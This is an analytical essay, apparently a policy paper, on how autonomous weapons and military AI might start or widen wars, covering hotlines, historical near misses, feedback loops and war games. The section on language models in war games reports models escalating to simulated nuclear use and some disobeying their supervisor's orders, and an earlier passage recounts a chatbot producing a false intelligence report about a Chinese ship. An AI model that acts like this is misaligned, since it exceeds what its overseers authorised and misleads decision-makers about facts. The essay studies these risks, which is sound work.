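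But governments can agree on rules of conduct for equipment without approving of it. The 1972 agreement did not endorse nuclear-armed warships, and the two governments signed it at the same summit as their first limits on strategic weapons. An autonomous incidents agreement could apply to all uncrewed craft, armed or unarmed, and could state that it does not affect any future ban. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that it may be too early for agreed limits, because governments are still deciding how they want to use AI for national security, but that they can already reduce risk through transparency and cooperation.

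The worry is more convincing when a government offers voluntary measures in place of a treaty, as the United States did in November 2026. Horowitz and Scharre themselves warn that a broad code of conduct might reduce momentum for further cooperation. Narrow rules carry less of this risk, because nobody could plausibly claim that a minimum distance between ships settles whether machines may target people.

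Safety rules might also encourage governments to take more risks. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, came close to this argument in June 2023, when he said that the best way to avoid dangerous encounters was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away from China. On this view, rules that make American patrols safer allow them to continue. The record of the 1972 agreement suggests that the effect is limited. Incidents fell by more than half, which should not have happened if captains had offset all the added safety by taking more risks.

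Exchanging test methods raises a similar problem, because each rival may help the other build more effective weapons. The United States would have to decide whether it was safer facing Chinese drones that worked well or ones that sometimes fired by mistake. It would probably prefer reliable drones in peacetime, when neither side wants a fight, but might prefer unreliable ones in a war.

A hotline could also encourage risk, because a government that expects its rival to accept a claim of malfunction might order a small attack and blame the software. States could discourage this by making a drone's owner pay for whatever it destroys, whether or not anyone ordered the attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) explain that a promise is more credible if whoever made it would lose something by breaking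 it. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects already makes the launching state pay for harm on the ground without proof of fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Moscow paid three million Canadian dollars.

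## How an unreliable system could start or widen a conflict

A fault in a military system can lead to fighting in four ways. A weapon may fire at the wrong target. It may hit the right target, but a rival may misread the attack. Two opposing systems may react to each other faster than people can step in. People may also act on bad advice from a machine that cannot fire at all. Rules of conduct, hotlines and compensation can prevent a war only if they interrupt these events, and a measure that works against one may not stop the others.

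### Firing at the wrong target

A false engagement, in which a weapon fires by mistake, leads to war only if the shot does enough harm for the rival's leaders to care, they retaliate, and the weapon's owner strikes back rather than accepting the retaliation. If each of these three steps followed half the time, to take an invented figure, one false engagement in eight would lead to sustained fighting. Halving the chance of any one step would halve the chance of sustained fighting. In a crisis, though, all three steps probably become more likely. If each happened 80 percent of the time, about half of all false engagements would lead to sustained fighting.

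Commanders can prevent a mistaken shot by keeping the weapon away from a rival's forces, restricting what it may attack or requiring an officer's approval. If it fires anyway, it does less harm when the target has no crew. The weapon's owner can then admit the error and offer compensation, and the rival's leaders can wait for an explanation before responding.

The American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide and trusted the computer. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after Patriot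 computers showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that an officer had ordered the launchers made ready but had not given an order to fire, and that the battery fired because it was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. Britain and the United States investigated Patriot's downing of the British Tornado and kept fighting on the same side. British ministers did not have to wonder whether Washington had meant to kill the two airmen, but a rival that lost a plane in the same way would have to consider that possibility.

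A crew under pressure can fire on the wrong target even when its system has recorded accurate data. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. According to the US Navy's investigation, crew members under stress and expecting an attack told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. One later explanation is that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant American plane that was descending. An officer who entered the old number would then have read that plane's altitude. The crew had little time to notice the mistake, because the airliner had taken off only seven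 minutes before it was hit.

Iran's leaders believed the attack was deliberate, but they did not widen the war. Two weeks later they accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq, and some historians think the shootdown hastened that decision by convincing them that the United States was about to join the war against them. A mistaken attack can therefore push a weak and exhausted state towards peace, but a state that expected to win, or feared losing its nuclear forces, might react very differently.

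The closest case between nuclear-armed rivals involved an ordinary cruise missile, a BrahMos that India launched by accident on 9 March 2022. It flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong. India took two days to admit the accident, and Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between the two militaries. India later dismissed three air force officers for breaking procedure. Pakistan had several reasons to suspect an accident: India had fired only one missile, had done so in peacetime, and had not followed it with another attack. If a swarm of drones fired by mistake during a border clash, the other side would have none of these clues.

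A government may also reject the claim that an incident was an accident and still not retaliate. On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Moscow denied that it had meant to hit anything there, Belarus suggested that jamming had sent drones off course, and President Trump said it could have been a mistake. Poland's government insisted that the incursion was deliberate, but it asked its allies for consultations and better air defences and did not strike Russia. Polish leaders did not want a fight, and restraint was easier because no one in Poland had died.

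### Hitting the right target and being misread

Inadvertent escalation can begin without any malfunction. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to signal it to surface. The American sailors did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear weapon. Washington had explained the signal to Moscow, but the explanation did not reach the submarine. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the captain thought a war might already have started and ordered a nuclear torpedo readied before other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Other veterans dispute how close he came to firing it.

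Autonomous weapons could make such misreadings more likely by acting in ways that look planned. In a hypothetical case, a navy scatters thirty drones along a disputed coast with orders to sink missile boats that leave port. A storm keeps the rival's boats in harbour for two days. When it clears, five boats sail from five ports within the same minute, and five drones sink them. The navy had expected to sink the occasional boat over several weeks. The rival sees five simultaneous attacks along 300 kilometres of coast, and its generals may reasonably conclude that an invasion has begun.

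Greater reliability may make this problem worse. When a drone does something alarming, a rival may suspect a fault if the navy operating it is known for careless software, but will assume the action was deliberate if that navy has spent years advertising how well it tests its drones. The United States runs this risk when it cites its own testing as a reason for trust. In quieter times, though, the same reputation would help by giving rivals less reason to expect accidents.

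The owner can prevent this escalation before the attack by telling the rival which targets its weapons will pursue and where. It can also require an officer's approval for attacks on targets the rival probably considers vital, such as missile submarines and early-warning radars, and cap the number of attacks a group of drones may make in an hour. A cap of one would have saved four of the five boats and given an officer time to notice how the attacks looked. After the attack, a hotline helps less than it does after a malfunction, because the owner cannot apologise for an error. It has to convince the rival that it wanted this attack and no more. Halting the drones for a while is probably the best evidence it can offer, though the rival might think they are regrouping.

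The other government can also stop the escalation by checking what the rest of its enemy's forces are doing. An invasion needs transport ships, fuel and troops at the ports, and satellite pictures or radio intercepts might show within a few minutes that none of these had moved. A government whose forces respond automatically would not have time to check.

### Two systems reacting to each other

Two opposing systems can turn a small exchange of fire into a large one without any further mistake by either of them. In a simple illustration, not a forecast, each side's software answers the other's last move with 1.1 times the force. Side A fires 10 shots, side B answers with 11, and A answers those with about 12. Each round, in which both sides reply once, multiplies A's fire by 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. If a round takes five seconds, A's fire grows by a factor of 1.21¹⁰, or about 6.7, in ten rounds,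 which take 50 seconds. An officer who needs half a minute to work out what is happening will find the exchange already about three times as intense as when it began.

If A responds to each of B's moves at *a* times its level, and B responds to each of A's at *b* times its level, the level after *n* rounds is (*ab*)ⁿ times the starting level. The exchange grows if *ab* is above one and dies away if it is below one. Between the world wars, the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races and found a similar condition.

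| Side A's factor | Side B's factor | Product | Level after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 times the start |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.045 | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.35 times |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.28 times |

One restrained side can therefore calm an exchange with an aggressive one, but answering each move with slightly less force than the other side used is not always enough, as the second row shows. If the aggressive side answers each move with 1.1 times the force used against it, the restrained side needs to answer with less than 0.91 times.

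Speed is dangerous because many rounds can pass before anyone can change the factors. It does not affect whether the exchange grows. If each round took an hour, ten rounds would still multiply the fire by 6.7, but both governments would have ten hours to order a halt.

Unreliable sensors can push the product of the two sides' response ratios above one even when both sides want calm. If each side programs its weapons to answer with 0.95 times the force they detect, but each system overcounts incoming shots by 20 percent, each side answers with 1.14 times the force actually used against it. The product is then about 1.3, and the exchange grows nearly fourteenfold in ten rounds. Engineers testing either system alone might consider a 20 percent overcount harmless, or even prudent in a defensive weapon.

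Real exchanges would not follow such a neat curve, partly because ammunition runs out. If side A carried only 100 shots in the first example, it would use them up in the fifth round, after about 25 seconds. Software may also ignore small provocations and respond to a larger one with all available weapons. The danger could continue after the shooting stopped, because both governments would see the wrecked ships and have to decide whether to send more.

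There is no public record of two rivals' autonomous weapons fighting each other in this way, but a small incident between friendly ships shows how such a fight might start. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar, to defend against an Iraqi missile. The frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, and nobody was hurt. The incident went no further because nothing on the Missouri was set to return fire automatically.

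*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of dangers from AI, compares interacting weapons to the trading programs that helped cause the "flash crash" on the American stock market. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. According to US regulators, a fund's program was set to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program responded to the high trading volume by selling faster.

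An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange in Chicago then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed because the pause had given buyers time to return. But many individual shares kept falling for several minutes on other exchanges, and some sold for a cent. The older circuit breakers, which halt the whole stock market, did not trigger because the index had not fallen far enough. Exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. In June 2010 regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any major share whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes.

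A military circuit breaker would work on the same principle. It might stop a patrol from firing after three rounds until an officer approves more. In the first example, that would halt the exchange after 15 seconds, before its intensity had doubled. Officers can also separate the two forces or program their own systems to respond with less force than they receive. Rivals could agree on such limits, but one side's pause would be enough to end a pure feedback loop, because the other side's software would have nothing to respond to.

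The comparison with markets is limited because no authority can halt both the American and Chinese navies the way an exchange can halt all its traders, and a sinking, unlike a trade, cannot be canceled. A navy that installs its own circuit breaker also takes a risk because it cannot tell within 15 seconds whether it is facing a feedback loop or a real attack. An enemy who learned about the breaker could fire just enough to trigger it, then attack the patrol once it stopped firing. The breaker would be safest on patrols that a navy could tolerate losing, and hardest to accept on the weapons that protect a crewed ship from missiles.

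### Acting on bad advice

Software that only advises people can start a crisis even when no autonomous weapon is involved. The software gives a false warning or a false identification, people believe it, and they order or prepare an attack. People have more chances to break this chain than the others because it has more human steps. An analyst can check the software's output against the original data, a second source can contradict it, or a commander can ask where it came from. If an attack still happens, the victim's government can decide not to retaliate.

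Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, broke such a chain on 26 September 1983. He was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. Tensions were already high because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

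Accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war may overstate how close war was. He had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would still have had to order a response, and within minutes their radars would have shown no missiles. But they would have been deciding while believing that warheads were on the way, and in 1983 some of them seriously feared an American surprise attack.

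In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing only anonymous sources. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship, according to a summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). Two of those four said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said military aircraft were already in the air.

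The error began when an analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that commanders are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. The format therefore hid how weak the evidence was from the people who had to act on it. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

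CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence about the manifest originated, answered CNN's questions. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate both the episode and a strike on Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated maps. Their letter did not independently establish either failure, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

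The chatbot only gave advice, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered it. It could mislead the military only because the analyst missed the error and officials did not look closely until aircraft were flying. One source told CNN that similar false outputs had turned up elsewhere in American intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Intelligence officials also said that the rapid adoption of AI was putting analysts under pressure to report faster. Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai similarly said in Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, that the danger arises when speed comes before verification.

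One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but earlier incidents between the US and China give some reason to doubt that. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. US warships and aircraft followed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, and the inspectors found no such chemicals. Washington refused to apologise, and Beijing was furious, but there was no fighting. In November 2025 American forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized military goods on their way from China to Iran, according to The Wall Street Journal, and no fighting followed then either. A boarding in spring 2026 could have gone worse, because the region was already at war and Chinese sailors might have resisted and died.

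Even fatal mistakes have not always led to war. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had worked out the wrong location, and the databases that should have flagged the embassy still listed its old address. These errors did not involve AI. An intelligence officer doubted the target before the strike but failed to stop it. Most Chinese people did not believe it was an accident, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings. Beijing suspended military contacts, and Washington later paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims.

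AI could still make bad advice more dangerous by making it harder to check. Petrov could compare an alarm with a separate radar network and with his own idea of how a war would begin. When a chatbot merges all the available sources into one fluent answer, its user has less to compare that answer with, unless they go back to the originals. An army could reduce this problem by labelling AI-assisted reports and requiring a second analyst, working without the chatbot, to confirm any finding that would justify using force against a nuclear power. This would slow urgent operations, but the ship's voyage probably left plenty of time for it.

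### What the incidents prove

Petrov, the officers on B-59 and whoever questioned the report on the Chinese ship prevented something worse. The crew of the Vincennes caused that incident by overriding good data. In the Tornado incident, a machine made the error and people accepted it. None of these incidents began a war between great powers.

On an optimistic reading, wars happen only when governments want to fight. Pakistan, Poland, Iran and China all had a grievance and an opportunity to retaliate, but each decided against a wider war. The political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three that began because one side feared an imminent attack and struck first. If even the fear of attack so rarely starts a war, an isolated malfunction is unlikely to do so. On this view, accidents with autonomous weapons will kill people and lead to apologies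 and payments, much as accidents caused by faulty missiles and inaccurate maps already do.

The pessimistic reading is that rivals have so far been careful or lucky, and that autonomy would remove the conditions that helped them avoid war. Petrov had minutes to think, Pakistan had one unarmed missile to assess, and American officials had hours to reread a report. If two swarms met, officers might have less than a minute. There are also too few cases to prove much. If each dangerous incident carried a one-in-four chance of war, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of ten in a row passing without war. And the record is biased toward incidents that ended safely, because few historians would have survived a nuclear war to study the error that caused it.

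The optimists have the stronger case about single errors in peacetime. Leaders have repeatedly responded to these without going to war, even when people died or the leaders suspected malice. There is much less evidence about many errors at once during a crisis, and there is no recorded case of two rivals' autonomous weapons escalating against each other. Neither the absence of such wars nor the past near misses, none of which arose this way, shows whether feedback between weapons would lead to war.

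Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Navies could publish how often their automatic defences have tracked or fired at the wrong object, including the cases they settled quietly. Researchers could then compare the number of errors with the number of crises. They may also learn from archives what leaders believed when they held back, though usually decades later. War games can put officers in such situations now, but without the grief of losing a real crew.

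Feedback between weapons is easier to study, because allies could test it without waiting for an accident. Britain and the United States could each develop patrol software separately, run the two systems against each other at sea with blank ammunition, and measure how strongly each responds to the other. If the product of the two response factors stayed below one in fog, under jamming and with faulty sensors, there would be much less reason to fear that such systems could suddenly start a battle. The result would still depend on the allies' software resembling that of China or Russia, and neither country is likely to share its software for testing.

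The investigation that the senators requested could be particularly useful for understanding the risk from bad advice if it counted the false AI-assisted reports that reached commanders and identified who caught them. The Chinese ship was an exception if reviewers routinely stopped such reports at an analyst's desk, but if most got as far as the aircraft, the military has been relying on someone becoming suspicious at the last moment.

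## What war games and simulations show about machines and escalation

Nobody has recorded a fight between two rivals' autonomous weapons, so much of the evidence about how one might go comes from war games. Players, often officers or officials, respond to an invented crisis, and umpires or fixed rules determine what happens next. A war game can show that a chain of events is plausible, but not how probable it is. The best-known games seem to conflict. In one, machines widened a war in ways their owners could not manage, while in others, players with military experience chose not to strike back after losing a drone.

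### Machines that act faster than their owners

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND built a game for their 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It was set in a future where China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had autonomous forces. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used those settings to signal resolve. A commander who lets his ships fire without his approval shows the enemy that he may be unable to stop an attack, but he also gives up the chance to stop one.

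The speed of the machines led to inadvertent escalation. In a 2020 RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming*, Wong said the machines had escalated in ways that humans "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The fighting spread until people died, though her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might just destroy each other without anybody caring. After the first deaths, she said, it was "a different game". Her team also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. For example, a captain may be reassured to see another ship withdraw slowly with its guns turned away, but a program that only tracks distances would not register where the guns are pointing.

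This was a single game with no crewed version for comparison, so the scenario may have caused the escalation rather than the machines. People also had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, and a team worried about speed may have imagined fast and reckless ones.

The Center for a New American Security and Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran a similar game set around 2030. An American carrier group went to help the Philippines against Chinese incursions, and both powers deployed large fleets of uncrewed craft. The expert players concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its own craft even if China refused to, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argued that Washington would probably program its craft that way anyway, and that accidents become less likely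 if even one side behaves predictably. The players' conclusion was a judgement, and researchers would need to compare many games with and without the rules to show that they prevent clashes.

### Restraint after the loss of a drone

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether people respond differently to an enemy shooting down an aircraft if it has a crew. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia uses a missile to shoot down a US reconnaissance plane over neighbouring Dakastan, a fictional US ally. Four teams were told that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

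All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. One drone team planned to escort later flights with fighters and threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. But all four thought bombing Katunia would risk too much for a machine, and some members joked about the loss. The teams that had lost a crew spoke more angrily and wanted to weaken Katunia's air defences so that it could not kill more Americans.

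The pattern is unlikely to be chance, even with only seven games. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to propose strikes anyway, the probability that they would be exactly the three whose aircrew had died is 1 in 35. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if half of all such teams would strike after losing a drone, all four teams that lost one would decline about 6 percent of the time.

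Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses to an attack on an aircraft, from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even when the pilot had been captured or rescued. They seem to have regarded an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious even if it killed no one.

The games have weaknesses that matter for autonomous weapons. No team played Katunia, so no opponent could misread the American response or attack again. The players represented military planners, but a president makes the final decision and may be more cautious. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed all 31 people aboard, Richard Nixon sent a large fleet but did not attack. The drone in the scenario was also unarmed and flown remotely, and it was the target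 of the attack. An autonomous weapon can be the attacker, and an uncrewed boat that sinks a frigate by mistake can still kill the frigate's crew.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is not only American. Lin-Greenberg points out that Russia publicly ignored Turkey's shooting down of a Russian drone in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month. Even then, Russia did not attack Turkey itself.

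Restraint after a drone is shot down makes drones safer to attack. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found that players who expected no retaliation were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. Because leaders are also more willing to risk drones than crews, he expects more frequent but usually less intense confrontations, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report of a talk he gave.

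The total danger depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals have two clashes a year over crewed aircraft, each with a 10 percent chance of leading to wider fighting. That gives an expected 0.2 wider fights a year. If they switch to drones and have six clashes a year, each with a 3 percent chance, the expected number falls to 0.18. With ten clashes it rises to 0.3, so the drones have made wider fighting more likely overall even though each clash is less likely to lead to it.

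### Iran's shootdown of an American drone in 2019

The closest real case to Lin-Greenberg's scenario was on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone. President Trump called off the strikes he had prepared, and the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iran instead. The drone cost about $130 million, many times the price of a Predator, but Trump stressed that nobody was in it and said a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone.

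Trump's decision not to strike Iran supports the games' findings less neatly than this suggests. None of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams proposed a strike, whereas Trump approved one and stopped it shortly before it began. His stated objection was to the number of Iranians who might die. If his generals had offered him an empty radar site to bomb, he might have retaliated even though no Americans had died.

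Events six months later are better evidence that casualties mattered. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq, which Washington blamed on an Iranian-backed militia, killed an American contractor. US aircraft bombed the militia two days later, and within a week Trump had ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Trump faced the same rival as in June, but the circumstances differed because a crowd had also attacked the American embassy in Baghdad.

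An Iranian commander said that Iran had decided not to shoot down an American P-8 aircraft, with 35 people aboard, that was flying near the drone. If he was telling the truth, the drone may have saved those people's lives, but it also gave Iran a target it could attack without expecting a war.

### Language models in the role of leaders

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models, the programs behind chatbots. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early study in 2024. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model played all eight invented nations in ten runs of each of three scenarios, while another model described the consequences of their moves. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, as Fujimoto and Benz recount, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear attacks were rare. Those models are now obsolete,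 but Xu and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 with 12 newer ones, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

Rivera's study could not show whether people would have done any better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their answers. The game offered no nuclear options, and experts playing a game may be bolder than leaders in a real crisis.

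In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action at the same time, so either could bluff. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, appeared in 95 percent of the games. No model gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models without a deadline but won three quarters of those with one, so testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem passive.

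Payne also built accidents into the rules. With a small probability, a more violent action replaced the one a model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came from this rule rather than from its own choices. The rule resembles a malfunctioning weapon more closely than anything else in the language-model studies, because the attack is unintended and the rival isn't told so. But the number of games is small, and each one ended with a winner, which may have made the models less likely to compromise.

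League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that much of the escalation in AI war games comes from the games' rules. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have offered another explanation, that models learn from texts with many threats and much deterrence theory but few examples of compromise.

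League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in both its aims and its format, which let players describe any move instead of choosing from a menu. They propose several hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the aims and the menu separately. More runs of the same game would not settle the matter, because they would repeat any bias in it.

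In the largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models simpler questions about 151 scenarios. About half were crises in which a real nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. The researchers varied the state and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crises, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini had the highest rates of recommending both no escalation (58 percent of answers) and nuclear use (1.9 percent). Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

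Each answer was a single choice from a list, with no opponent to react, so the study cannot show how a crisis would develop. It does show that the advice is unstable, since all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. The prompt's language can matter too. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave models nine fixed rounds of a worsening crisis and asked for the tenth move, changing only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues. The test used one scripted crisis in which only the model's side had nuclear weapons, so the gap might be smaller if the enemy could retaliate.

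### What these results mean for weapons

The software that recognises targets on a drone does a much narrower job than a model playing a president, which has to estimate a rival's resolve and choose between a threat and a strike. The drone's software might give each object in an image a score, such as 0.94 for "tank", and the drone might attack if the score passes a set threshold. Its errors are misidentifications, such as labelling a tractor as a tank, rather than overly aggressive decisions. GLM's frequent nuclear threats therefore can't be used to estimate how often a drone will hit a bus by mistake.

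The language-model studies are more directly relevant to AI decision-support systems. A planning officer might ask a model for three possible responses to an incident and show them to a general. If the model tended to suggest force, the general might never see a milder option, even though a person made the decision. Analysts also want models to play the enemy. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes an exercise in which an AI played Russia against a human NATO team in the Arctic, partly to see whether experts would find its behaviour realistic. If such an opponent escalated because of the game's rules, officers could learn to expect attacks that Moscow would not make.

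These tests would not catch every kind of bad advice. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear components in 2026 made a factual error. It did not have to recommend force, because officers already knew how they would respond to such a shipment.

Language models may also move from giving advice to directing weapons. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence companies have built command software that assigns tasks to drones, and expect language models to become part of such tools. If a model decided which drones should respond to an attack, and how strongly, its tendency to escalate could affect their response. Armies would then need to test the model as Payne did, against an opponent and under time pressure, as well as testing each drone's aim.

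### Whether speed or the absence of crews matters more

The two sets of human games conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different moments in a crisis. Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to decide whether a loss justified retaliation, while in the RAND game the machines acted before their owners could decide. People can choose not to retaliate for the loss of a drone only if they get to decide before their own software responds.

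Whether an attack leads to escalation depends partly on whether its target has a crew. An exchange between drones can stay limited while it destroys only drones, but the RAND game showed that it may spread further. A faster exchange leaves less time to stop it before it reaches a crewed ship. The number and value of the losses also matter. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if repeated attacks reduce a country's ability to fight, and a country with a small fleet would reach that point sooner. A country might also fight over the loss of a drone that protected a missile submarine.

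The table sets out what the games with human players found.

| Target of the first attack | People decide whether to respond | Machines can respond first |
|---|---|---|
| No crew | No strikes by any of four teams (Lin-Greenberg) | Fighting spread until people died (RAND, one game with mixed forces) |
| Crew killed | Strikes proposed by all three teams (Lin-Greenberg) | No separate test |

An experiment could compare all four situations in the same crisis. Two teams of officers would each command a patrol near a disputed reef, with real patrol software controlling their drone boats. Early in each game, the organisers would secretly make one side's boat fire on the other side's vessel. As in Payne's simulation, only the side that fired would learn it was a fault. A random draw would decide whether the damaged vessel had a crew and whether the software could return fire without asking an officer.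 The organisers would measure how often the victim's side, or its software, then attacked a crewed ship or a target on land.

The experiment would need far more players than Lin-Greenberg had. Suppose 20 percent of games escalated without automatic return fire and 50 percent escalated with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, researchers would need about 80 games, or 640 officers if each side had four. Testing whether automatic fire cancels the restraint that follows the loss of a drone would take roughly four times as many games, because it means comparing two differences.

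Researchers could save money by running the two patrols against each other thousands of times without people. They would record the damage done before an officer could have stepped in, then show teams typical results and ask how they would respond. This would be less realistic, since the second team could not react, but it would separate what the software does from what people do afterwards.

If players showed restraint after losing an uncrewed boat, whether or not the software could return fire, the American claim that uncrewed vessels calm crises would be much stronger. If that restraint disappeared when the software fired back automatically, navies would have good reason to require an officer's approval before a drone fired to protect another drone, while leaving automatic defences on for crewed ships. Chinese and Russian officers would also have to play, at least in games run in their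 own countries, because otherwise the American navy would be guessing at their restraint from how Americans behaved.

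## How far testing can establish that an autonomous weapon is reliable

Armed forces use test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to estimate how often an autonomous weapon would fire at the wrong target. War games cannot provide this estimate because they usually begin after the weapon has fired. The American case against a treaty depends heavily on TEVV. Testing finds many faults that engineers can fix. But proving that serious errors are rare takes more trials than most programmes can run, and the proof holds only for conditions like those tested.

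### Testing one weapon from design to retest

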